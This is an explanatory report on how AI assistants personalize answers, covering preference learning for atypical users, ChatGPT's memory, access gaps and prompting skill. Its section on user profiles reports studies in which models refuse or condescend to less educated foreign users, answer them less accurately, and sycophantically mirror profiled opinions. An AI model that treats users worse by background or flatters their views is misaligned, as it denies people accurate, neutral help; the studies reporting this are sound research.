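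The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Method | First test, minority | First test, majority | Second test, minority | Second test, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Group preference optimization | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
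| Learned vector per user (P-RLHF) | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Group preference optimization, which adapted quickly in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, got about two-thirds of the minority's choices wrong. In the first test, the minority would have been better off without personalization. Learning a vector for each user helped a great deal, so pooling can work for atypical users.

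PAFO reduces the gap further by requiring more work from the developer, who trains one model on data from all users, fine-tunes a copy of it for each minority group, and then trains a single model to reproduce the judgments of these specialist models. Users still supply 20 pairs each, which takes about 20 minutes. The developer needs to know who belongs to which group during training, but not afterwards. In the first test, a minority specialist model used on its own reached 86.7% accuracy for the minority, but accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5%. The combined model avoided that loss but lost much of the minority's gain, and its minority users remained 16 points behind the majority.

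Other work found almost no gap between small and large groups of users. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorted users into groups of very different sizes and reported an average accuracy of 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every example did. If small groups had fared much worse, the first figure would have been clearly lower. Group averages can still hide a person who fits poorly into any group, and that person is the most likely to need extra teaching.

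*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) sets each user's weights from that user's choices alone, without borrowing from other people's. All users answer the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, picking one of three or four answers to each. Beforehand, a language model reads the questionnaire and proposes 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour, and a smaller model scores every answer on each feature. The user's choices then set a weight for each feature. Given 50 choices per user, the method correctly predicted which of four explanations a user would prefer in 75% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy held up with only 16 choices. Computing the weights for all eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor.

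GPT-4o simulates all the users in *FaST*, including one with atypical tastes. Grog, a half-orc barbarian in a fantasy game, likes to charge at his problems, but most of the available actions were more measured. Even the actions chosen for him scored only 2.87 out of 5 for fit, against an average of 3.46 across all ten characters. After learning from those choices, the system wrote new actions that scored 3.30 for Grog and 3.55 on average. His score was still below average, but by 0.25 points instead of 0.59. A person can therefore teach a system something by consistently picking the least unsuitable answer, provided the answers differ in the respect that matters to them.

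### What happens with real people

The number of examples that is enough in a simulation is probably too low for real people. Simulated users usually make perfectly consistent choices, while people waver, especially when they care little about a question or the answers are nearly the same.

Cai and colleagues tested meta-learning on real choices from 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 annotators of Reddit summaries. It predicted 65.3% of the PRISM choices, compared with 64.4% for a standard reward model that ignored who was choosing. For the Reddit annotators, with 100 training pairs each, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%. Most of the other personalized methods barely improved on the standard model, and several did worse.

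Average accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was about 38%, even though the training gave extra weight to users whose choices were hard to predict. Without that weighting, it was less than a point lower. Some of this shortfall must be chance, because PRISM has few test pairs per person. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, and each user had 15 test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 43% by chance alone. Some users may also be hard to predict because they click carelessly, not because their preferences are unusual.

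Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated what the crowd contributes from what the individual adds. They split each user's weights into two parts,

*w*_u = *w̄* + δ_u,

where *w̄* is common to everyone and δ_u is that person's deviation. They could then set every δ_u to zero and see how much accuracy fell. On Community Alignment, Meta's dataset of human choices, it did not fall measurably, even for people who had supplied 200 pairs or more. PRISM showed no reliable benefit from the individual part either.

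The researchers also tried to teach the system the preferences of 60 new users. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of these users' choices. The system predicted 65.4% after learning from five pairs per person and 66.1% after 50 pairs, so 50 minutes of teaching did not improve its predictions. In PRISM-X, too, individual codes added very little to pooled ratings.

The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. In a synthetic test where users often wanted opposite things, a person's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single set shared by everyone. When the researchers added an artificial disagreement to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, with only 15 pairs per user. The method could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the model's representation of the text does not capture.

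Eldagla and colleagues also could not reproduce the high accuracy reported for LoRe, a shared-factor method from 2025. They found that its published code formatted preferred answers as ordinary text and rejected ones as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could spot the right answer by its punctuation. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

People's preferences can differ widely and still be hard for a system to learn. How firm Ruth wants to be depends on whom she is writing to, and one fixed weight for firmness would average out those differences. A plain instruction about the letter avoids that problem because it is clear where it applies. The disappointing results are about learning from comparisons, so they don't show that Ruth would gain little from typing "four lines, firm".

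### Teaching a system to understand atypical speech

Speech recognition poses a similar problem for people whose speech is hard for standard systems to recognize, for instance because of cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. Users of Google's Project Relate each record hundreds of phrases so that it can adapt to their voices. If each phrase takes ten seconds, 300 phrases take 50 minutes. Someone who tires quickly when speaking may have to spread the work over several days, while a person with typical speech can use a standard system without recording anything.

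The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, pools recordings from many people with atypical speech so that developers can improve speech recognition. Volunteers still have to make the recordings, but people who didn't take part can also benefit.

Pooling has an advantage with speech that it lacks with letters, because the speakers agree on the right result. If two people pronounce "water" differently, both want the same word on the screen, and one recognizer can learn both pronunciations. Ruth's and Daniel's choices about letters, by contrast, pull a shared reward model in opposite directions. But someone who sounds like nobody in the pool may still have to record their own phrases, even after the shared recognizer has improved for others with the same condition.

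## Can the system work out preferences without being taught?

Suppose Ruth has used the same assistant for months and has cut the pleasantries from every draft. A system that learned from those edits could make her next letter short and firm without asking her to compare answers or write an instruction. This is inference, which means guessing what users want based on their behaviour, their words or people who resemble them. It takes none of Ruth's time and can pick up preferences she has never put into words. If it worked perfectly, people with unusual tastes would gain the most, because they have the most to explain.

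### How automatic memory works

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the system wrote notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, the company added a background process that draws on past chats without waiting for a cue. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the version released in June 2026, which combines many conversations into one picture of the user and revises it over time. For example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. Paying users in the United States got this version first. OpenAI planned to extend it to free users within weeks, having cut the computing needed to serve them about fivefold.

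Users rarely ask for the memories that ChatGPT keeps. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues examined 2,050 memories from the donated chat histories of 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe. They searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" and "save". Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed such a request, and the system created the rest unprompted. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share, 4.64% of 7,051 memories, among users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A keyword search misses requests that are worded unexpectedly, but it would have to miss a great many to change the result. Both studies cover the older notes, and the 2026 system depends even less on explicit requests.

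Most of the notes were accurate. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each memory with what the user had written. It classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user, 14% as following logically from what the user wrote, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not have access to. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That guess is harmless, but if Daniel helped a neighbour write to a debt collector, ChatGPT could similarly infer that Daniel was in debt and store that as a note.

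Users also can't easily predict what the system will keep. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tried to give two ChatGPT accounts a set of political views. Repeating statements up to ten times produced no memories. The system began to save them only when the prompts discussed the views, gave reasons and answered its questions, and one memory took eight prompts.

### From a choice to a persona

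A list of facts about Ruth isn't enough to determine how to write to her landlord. Persona inference tries to fill that gap by inferring from a choice what sort of person might have made it. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave a large Llama model existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers and asked what sort of person would prefer each one. One pair concerned taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people would prefer the short, direct answer, but a practical person might want the rejected one, which also covered packaging. The researchers then trained a smaller Llama model to write the preferred answers from the prompt and the matching description.

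Training with descriptions helped most with uncommon preferences. Balepur and colleagues compared their model with one trained on the same pairs without descriptions, and gave both the same description of the user at test time. An AI judge assessed how well the answers suited that user and how good they were in general. Averaged over both criteria and excluding ties, the new model won about 57% of comparisons when the descriptions came from popular answers and about 62% when they came from rejected ones. Eight students also tried both models with descriptions they wrote themselves. The new model's answers suited them clearly better on one set of prompts and slightly better on another.

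In all these tests, though, the model received a description, and the students had to type theirs. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use a description of an unusual user, but not that a system can produce one from that user's behaviour.

Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, tested that missing step with simulated versions of 50 famous people. GPT-4 wrote a description of each person from a few of their preferred answers, without seeing the name. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wording had an overlap of 0.29 with a description written by a model that knew the name, compared with 0.26 for the description of a randomly chosen person. For Zephyr, a smaller model, the scores were 0.23 and 0.22. Word overlap is a crude measure, and both models date from 2023. Even so, models trained to use inferred descriptions served people outside the training data more evenly. The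 idea seems sound, but a few choices may not reveal much about the person who made them.

### Some people leave more evidence, and some risk more by leaving it

A system that infers preferences from conversations has much more to work with for some people than for others. In Zaman and Hoque's sample, the middle half of users had between 24 and 208 conversations each. ChatGPT had saved about one memory for every 25 conversations overall, which would give users at the ends of that range about one and eight memories. The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers had excluded people who had sent ten messages or fewer. Dash and colleagues recruited only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so their results are weak evidence about occasional users. Someone who opens the assistant twice a year mostly gets the population default, however good the inference is.

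Users who leave evidence of their preferences may also disclose sensitive information. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy was to avoid storing such information unless the user asked. GPT-4o nevertheless classed 7% of the memories as data with special protection under European law, such as information on health or religion, and 35% of participants had health information in their memories. These figures are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' only about three-quarters of the time.

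The same disclosure can harm one person much more than another. Ruth may not mind if her sister reads about her lung condition. Someone who hides HIV treatment from relatives could lose a great deal if a shared phone displayed it. Zaman and Hoque used a language model to grade the privacy risk of health details in 179,057 conversations. It rated 4.1% of women's conversations as high or extreme risk, compared with 3.4% of men's. The share was 5.5% in Brazil and between 3.2% and 3.4% in the other three countries. The researchers suggest that long waits for public health care lead Brazilians to ask ChatGPT instead. If so, people with poor access to a doctor also reveal the most, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

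A user can avoid some of this by asking in general terms. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword revealing requests, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. Over 94% of the reworded requests no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user. Without such a tool, people have to spot the risk and reword the request themselves. They also get answers that suit them less well, as Daniel does when he leaves out his visa.

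### When the system reacts to who the user seems to be

A model may treat people worse once it has information about them, even if that information is correct. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, then checked whether the answers changed. Each question had one right answer, so the user's background should not have mattered.

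One experiment used pairs of biographies of people from the same country with the same hobbies but different levels of education. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Biography before the question | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
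| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus did far worse when the user was both Iranian and less educated. Llama 3 did worse with any biography, which looks more like distraction than prejudice. GPT-4 hardly changed in this experiment, but in another its science score fell by two to three points for less educated users. All three models also answered questions about misconceptions less accurately when the user's biography showed limited English.

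Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. When a Russian villager asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told him that the question did not relate to his interests, such as fishing and old cars. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

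These biographies were blunter than anything most people would type, and the researchers acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect. But they also point out that a memory feature could supply a similar description automatically. A user who doesn't mention her schooling in a question could still get an answer shaped by what she said about it months earlier.

People also reveal things about themselves without stating any facts. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) examined what language models associate with speakers of African American English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced positive words such as "brilliant" when race was explicit, but negative words such as "lazy" when only dialect identified the speakers. Human feedback had apparently taught the models to avoid open racism without removing the prejudice.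 Deleting stored memories about a user would not help, because the user's dialect is in every message.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested newer models and found something different. It asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings about race, gender, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man and a sales executive. In others the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Stating a Black identity led to more refusals. Writing in dialect brought refusals close to zero, and the completions were closer to the Wikipedia sentences that the openings came from, but also more negative, especially about politics and religion.

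This doesn't contradict Hofmann and colleagues, since a model can answer someone readily and still associate them with bad qualities. The result rests on one invented instruction per dialect. Those instructions asked for help in a chatty way, while the plain English control just told the model to write a sentence, so friendliness may explain part of the difference. Still, a user could be treated differently for stating an identity than for showing it in how they write, and couldn't tell which had affected an answer.

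### What a profile does to unrelated answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for subtler changes. They ran their 3,000-case test, PRISK, on 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered under four conditions: with no information about the user; with excerpts from past conversations; with a profile of ten attributes, such as age, health and opinions; and with both the excerpts and the profile. The table shows average scores out of 100, where higher is better.

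| What PRISK measures | No information | Past conversations | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 95.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Including options useful to this user | 81.3 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Staying neutral about the user's opinions | 86.9 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

The irrelevant details were often just odd. When a retired police officer asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared it to crime statistics. Models differed a lot on this measure. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 scored 86.0 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

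Narrowed options could do more harm. On a question about ways to earn extra income, the models steered people aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts. They were less likely to suggest that people in poor health try consulting. This breakdown covers a single question, but the overall score counts only options that would have been useful to the person asking, so the models were leaving out useful suggestions, not just bad ones.

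The loss of neutrality is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gemini 2.5 Pro's neutrality score fell from 55.1 to 0.9 when it had a profile. When Wang and colleagues reversed the opinion in a profile, 94.8% of the answers reversed too.

PRISK is a stress test that uses complete profiles and synthetic conversations, chosen to tempt models into using them. A real product may hold less information and use it more selectively. Past conversations alone did less damage than profiles, but an automatically written summary of a user is more like a profile. Adding a profile also reduced accuracy on standard maths, common-sense and knowledge questions by up to 4.3 points in the newer models tested. That is far less than the 26 points Claude 3 Opus lost with the less educated Iranian user, but the figure covers all users together, so we can't tell from it whether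 less educated people still fare worse.

The gains that Balepur and colleagues reported came from testing descriptions that were mostly relevant to the question, while PRISK often supplied details that should have made no difference. A model that is better at following a description can help an unusual user, but it can also follow the description too far, as Balepur and colleagues saw when they gave their model irrelevant or harmful personas. A note that Ruth likes short letters is therefore safer than a note about her health, because it concerns the answer and gives the model less to speculate about.

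Developers can take on some of the work of preventing these errors. Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for including useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9.

### Which costs go away

A system that infers preferences correctly saves the user from typing them, repeating them and searching for a settings menu. But if it guesses wrong, the user has to notice the mistake and trace it to a memory before correcting it. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a feature that shows which information ChatGPT used in an answer and lets the user edit or delete it. Users may not think to look, however. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, it did not always notify them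 that it had saved a memory.

These controls work best for mistakes that people can see. Ruth can tell that a letter is too soft, but a woman who gets a list of side jobs that leaves out consulting has nothing to compare it with. In PRISK, profiles and past conversations together halved the share of useful options, yet annotators' average usefulness rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 out of 5. With a profile alone, the less neutral answers rated slightly higher than the neutral ones, at 4.1 against 3.9. People who like a distorted answer have no reason to correct it, and a system that learns from their satisfaction would count its guess as correct.

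Inference also changes when users have to think about what they disclose. Daniel can decide what to reveal when he writes an instruction, but with automatic memory he has to be careful in every conversation because he doesn't yet know what the system will keep. Frequent users with little to hide save the most effort. An occasional user with a sensitive reason for an unusual preference may still do better to state the preference and keep the reason private.

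## Who has access to AI systems and to their personal settings?

An AI system can learn little from someone who seldom uses it and nothing from someone who is offline. People may lack a system that fits their preferences because they have no access to one, rarely use one, or use one often but without its saved instructions or memory. A cheaper subscription might help someone who has run out of room for instructions, but it would not help someone without a phone.

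### People who are offline

The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026, or 76% of the world's population, and that 2 billion do not. The estimates draw on national household surveys, which usually ask whether someone has been online in the past three months. The agency fills in figures for countries that lack a recent survey. It also revises past estimates, and has raised its 2025 total from 6 billion to 6.1 billion.

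Internet access varies most with national income. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income ones. The other gaps are much smaller: 82% of city dwellers are online compared with 63% of rural people, 86% of those aged 15 to 24 compared with 74% of everyone else, and 79% of men compared with 74% of women.

Worldwide, 24% of people don't use the internet, but only 3% live outside the range of a 3G or better network. At least seven in eight people who are offline therefore live within range, and could connect if they had a phone, the money and a reason to. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the 2% that the ITU treats as affordable. For somebody on half the average income, it costs 12%. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

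An internet connection doesn't guarantee access to a particular assistant. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by ChatGPT messages sent per person and leaves out countries where the company does not operate.

### People who are online but seldom use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft bases the estimates on anonymized usage data from its own platforms, adjusted for the devices and operating systems people use, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft's coverage is limited.

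The report compares the Global North, roughly the wealthy industrialized countries, with the Global South, which includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. The second-quarter figures come from a report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The last column shows the North's share divided by the South's.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
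| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Measured in percentage points, AI use is growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, which Microsoft describes as a widening gap. The ratio between the two has hardly changed. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of users per head grew by about 5% in both groups. The South is following a similar path from a lower starting point, so the absolute gap still grows each quarter.

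Internet access accounts for a good part of the difference. Microsoft puts it at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access gives about 31 AI users per hundred internet users in the North and 23 in the South. If the South had the North's level of internet access and the same share of its internet users used AI as now, its share of AI users would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap. This calculation is rough because the internet figures are from 2024 and cover all ages, newcomers might use AI less than people already online, and Microsoft's method already builds internet access into its estimate of AI use. The rest of the gap would have to come from differences among people already online, such as digital skills and how well the systems handle their languages.

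The regional averages also combine countries with very different rates of use. In the second quarter, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 13.4% in Thailand. An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, found adoption below 10% in some of the least developed countries.

In the United States, younger adults are much more likely to use ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 44% of adults said they ever use ChatGPT, including 61% of those aged 18 to 29, 55% of those 30 to 49, 37% of those 50 to 64, and 19% of those 65 and older. A year earlier, the figures were 58% for the youngest group and 10% for the oldest, so the gap narrowed. Some of the rise may be due to a change in the question. Until 2025 Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether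 they had ever used it, and in 2026 it asked about other chatbots as well. Use also varied with education in Pew's 2025 survey, where about half of Americans with a university degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those with a high school education or less.

Microsoft put AI use in the United States at 31.3% for the first quarter of 2026, well below Pew's 44% for ChatGPT alone. Microsoft's figure should be higher, because it covers every generative AI product and excludes people over 64, who use ChatGPT least. Some people who told Pew they "ever" use ChatGPT may not have opened it that quarter, and Microsoft may miss some use on phones. A 13-point gap in a country this well studied is a reason to be cautious about small differences between other countries.

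Neither measure shows how often people use AI, because someone who used a chatbot once counts as much as someone who uses it all day. OpenAI's figures come closer because they count messages. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of 2026, but the share from people over 35 grew. More than half of the users whose gender the company could infer had typically feminine names. Several poorer countries rose in its ranking of messages per person, including Haiti, from 91st to 82nd, and Tanzania, from 102nd to 96th.

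This is good evidence that ChatGPT is no longer used mainly by young men, but weaker evidence that the gap between countries is closing. Tanzania can overtake six countries with similar usage without getting nearer to Singapore, and Austria also rose four places in the same quarter. The age figures cover only users who gave their age, and the analysis excludes company and university accounts. A group's share of messages can also differ from its share of users. If ten younger users send 100 messages each and ten older users send 20 each, the older users are half of the group but send a sixth of the messages.

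### People who use AI without its personal settings

OpenAI released ChatGPT's main personal features to subscribers first and to free users some weeks or months later.

| ChatGPT feature | Subscribers | Free users | Where it was missing at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | July 2023 | August 2023 | European Union, Britain |
| Saved memories | April 2024 | September 2024 | Europe, South Korea |
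| Memory drawn from past chats | April 2025 | June 2025, in a lighter form | European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland |

Anthropic released Claude's memory feature to business customers in September 2025, to individual subscribers in October, and to free users some months later. Google let Gemini subscribers save information about themselves in November 2024 and refer back to past chats in February 2025, both initially only in English. In January 2026, it began letting Gemini draw on a user's Gmail and photos, starting with subscribers in the United States.

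Free users have usually received personalization features later than paying users. The lasting differences are in capacity. For example, ChatGPT's free users can save only shorter instructions, and Anthropic offers chat search only to paying customers. People who use ChatGPT without logging in get neither memory nor saved instructions, and they may include people who share a phone and don't want to leave an account open on it.

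The order in which countries got memory features does not match the divide between the global North and South. Europeans and South Koreans, who are among the heavier users of AI, waited longer for ChatGPT's memory than subscribers in much poorer countries. Google started in English, which left out a different group of people. A Kenyan subscriber who wrote in English could save information in Gemini before a French subscriber who wrote in French.

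A feature's release date shows only when people could start using it. OpenAI's usage data, last updated in October 2026, break down a sample of messages by topic, plan type, age group and whether users' names are typically feminine or masculine. They do not include how many accounts contain saved instructions, or how many people have turned memory off or corrected what it stores.

Two studies, by Dash and colleagues and by Zaman and Hoque, found that users rarely ask ChatGPT to save a memory. This is only a hint of how many people use the settings, because the studies counted memories, and one person who saved 40 would produce the same figure as 40 people who saved one each. Both studies also left out light users, who may be the most likely to leave the settings alone.

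Providers could answer much of this from their own records. For each plan, country, language and age group, they could publish the share of accounts with any saved instructions, the share that changed them in the past year, and the share that ever edited or deleted a memory. They would also need to break these figures down by length of use, because new users have had less time to find the settings and the mix of new and long-term users differs between countries.

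Records alone would not show why someone left the box empty. Ruth might not know that it exists, might be unable to put her preference into words, or might find it easier to type "firm" each time. Daniel might leave it empty because the default already suits him. A survey could show whether people knew about the feature and whether the default answers suited them. An experiment could also show the box to a random half of the users who had never opened it. If many of them filled it in and kept using what they wrote, then not knowing about the feature was a large part of the problem. If few did, the company would still have to find out whether the others were content or had found the task too hard.

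### How missing users shape the default

People who don't use an AI system affect its default behavior by being missing from the chats and ratings that developers can learn from. If a developer samples messages at random, someone who sends three messages a month contributes a hundredth as much as someone who sends 300. Users who opt out of having their chats used for training to protect their privacy are also missing from this data, however often they write.

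Suppose one group wants an AI system to write soft letters, and another group of equal size wants firm ones. In this example, 93% of the first group and 32% of the second are online, the same shares as in high-income and low-income countries. (The link between income and taste in letters is invented.) If everyone online supplies the same amount of data, the group that wants firm letters supplies 0.32/(0.93 + 0.32), or about 26% of it, despite being half of the population. A system whose default matched the data would write firm letters about 26% of the time. That share would stay the same as long as everyone kept using the system.

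Now suppose that people use the system less when it suits them less. If *f* is the share of firm letters that the current default produces, and each group's use is proportional to how often it gets the letter it wants, the share in the next round of data is

0.32*f* / (0.32*f* + 0.93(1 − *f*)).

The share falls from 26% to 11%, then 4%, then 1%. This happens because the people who want firm letters have written less and less, and each new version of the system has learned from those who stayed. Nobody at the company has decided against firm letters. Ordinary training favours the most popular answer, so it could make them disappear sooner.

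Real systems should drift more slowly than this. Developers also use paid annotators, whose judgments don't depend on who uses the product. Some people keep using a system that suits them badly because they can't do the task alone. ChatGPT's audience has also been getting broader, at least by age and gender, which counteracts the drift. The ITU estimates that about 200 million more people are online in 2026 than in 2025. If they take up AI and use it as much as earlier users do, the default could move towards them. But they start with a default shaped by other people's data, and the example suggests that their first impressions matter, because those who leave early stop correcting it.

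Personal settings can also hide the default's failures from developers. If Ruth saves an instruction to write firmly, she may be happy with every letter from then on. A developer who looked only at her ratings would see no sign that the default had failed her. To learn from her, the developer would have to use her instruction as evidence about what the default should have been.

A developer can correct for a group's low numbers by giving more weight to the members who are present. In the example, counting each user from the firm group 2.9 times would restore its half of the data. This works only if the members who are online want the same things as those who are not, which is doubtful because city dwellers and young people are much more likely to be online. Wider recruitment for projects such as PRISM has the same limit, since participants have to be online to chat with the models. To find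 out what the 2 billion people who are offline would want, somebody would have to ask them in person, as household surveys do.

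## Does skill at instructing AI change what a user gets?

Two people can use the same assistant on the same subscription plan, and one may get better results because she is better at telling it what she wants. The effect of this skill is hard to measure, because people who write different instructions usually want different things. If Ruth gets a firm letter and Daniel gets a soft one, the letters reflect their tastes as well as their skill. To isolate skill, researchers have to give everyone the same goal.

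### Same car, same goal, different instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. Each participant's agents then bargained with other participants' agents over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal at any price in between created $4,000 for the two sides to divide. Without a deal, neither side gained anything. Everyone wrote one set of instructions for buying and one for selling, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked. Their bonus was their average gain in the two roles, divided by 1,000. A participant whose agents sold at $20,500 and bought at $19,000 would have gained $2,500 and $3,000, and earned $2.75.

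Results were, if anything, more spread out with AI agents than when people bargained with each other directly. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* puts the variance at 16.5% higher, which makes the typical distance from the average only about 8% greater. If the agents had simply pursued the goal they were given, everyone's results in this set-up should have been very similar. eLLMo sells simulated buyers and has an interest in showing that instructions matter, so its figures warrant some caution.

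Part of the extra spread has little to do with skill. People who bargain face to face often split the difference, which pulls prices towards the middle. According to eLLMo, about 35% of the deals between people were even splits, compared with about 14% of those between agents. In an interview with Empiricrafting, Alex Imas gave the same explanation and added that agents split the difference when instructed to.

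The text of the prompts explained 63% of the differences in outcome, while the personal characteristics the researchers measured explained about 16.9%. If both figures describe the same variation, participants' results depended heavily on what they wrote, and their characteristics predicted those results only roughly. Even identical prompts would have produced some variation, because language models choose their words partly at random.

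Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own goal "machine fluency." Their results may reflect effort as well as this skill, because the bonus was at most $4. Each person also wrote only one prompt per role, so a lucky phrase could be mistaken for lasting skill.

A better model made "not much of a difference", according to Imas and colleagues, but the effect of prompting skill may not last. Imas agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that people would soon rely on specialist bargaining agents, which would make the wording of a prompt less important. He described the experiment as proof that the effect can exist, not as a forecast of its size.

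Bargaining also differs from most uses of an assistant because one side's gain is the other's loss. If everyone wrote better instructions, the average share of the $4,000 would still be $2,000 per deal. By contrast, a tenant who learns to ask for a firm letter doesn't make anyone else's letter less firm.

### Failures that users miss

Everyday conversations have no assigned goal, so researchers must judge from the transcript whether the user got what they wanted. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, examined about 27,000 English conversations with OpenAI models from May 2023 to July 2025. The users had free access in exchange for letting the project publish their transcripts. The main analysis covers about 21,000 conversations and excludes two large batches, one built on a viral prompt for making images and another that probably came from an automated chat service.

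Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the conversations into four levels of fluency, based on whether users did things such as refining a request or passively accepting an answer. Three newer models looked for signs of failure, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, made the final decision. A failure was visible if the user showed that something had gone wrong, as Ruth would by complaining about a soft letter. It would be invisible if another tenant wanted a firm letter but accepted the soft one.

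| | Least fluent | Most fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Failures that were a mixture | 2% | 19% |
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The people who use AI best see it fail most often, which Potts and Sudhof call a paradox of fluency. They say this is because fluent users attempt harder tasks and object when an answer is wrong. Fluent users were also more likely to rescue part of a conversation that had gone badly. When the researchers controlled for task complexity, conversation length and subject, more fluent users were more successful.

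Novices miss a larger share of their failures, but fluent users have so many more failures that they may miss just as many overall. Multiplying the table's percentages gives purely invisible failures in about 21% of the least fluent conversations and 14% of the most fluent ones. Including mixed failures leaves the first figure at 21% but raises the second to 26%.

The link between fluency and visible failure also comes partly from how conversations are labeled. When a user objects to a bad answer, the objection makes the failure visible and makes the user look more fluent. The labels apply to conversations rather than users, so the same person could seem fluent at work and passive when asking for a recipe.

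It is especially hard for a model to tell from a transcript that a response didn't suit the particular user. If a tenant wanted a firm letter but never said so, a polite and competent draft looks like a success. The 24% failure rate for the least fluent users could therefore be an underestimate, since they reveal the least about what they wanted.

### Do people get better with practice?

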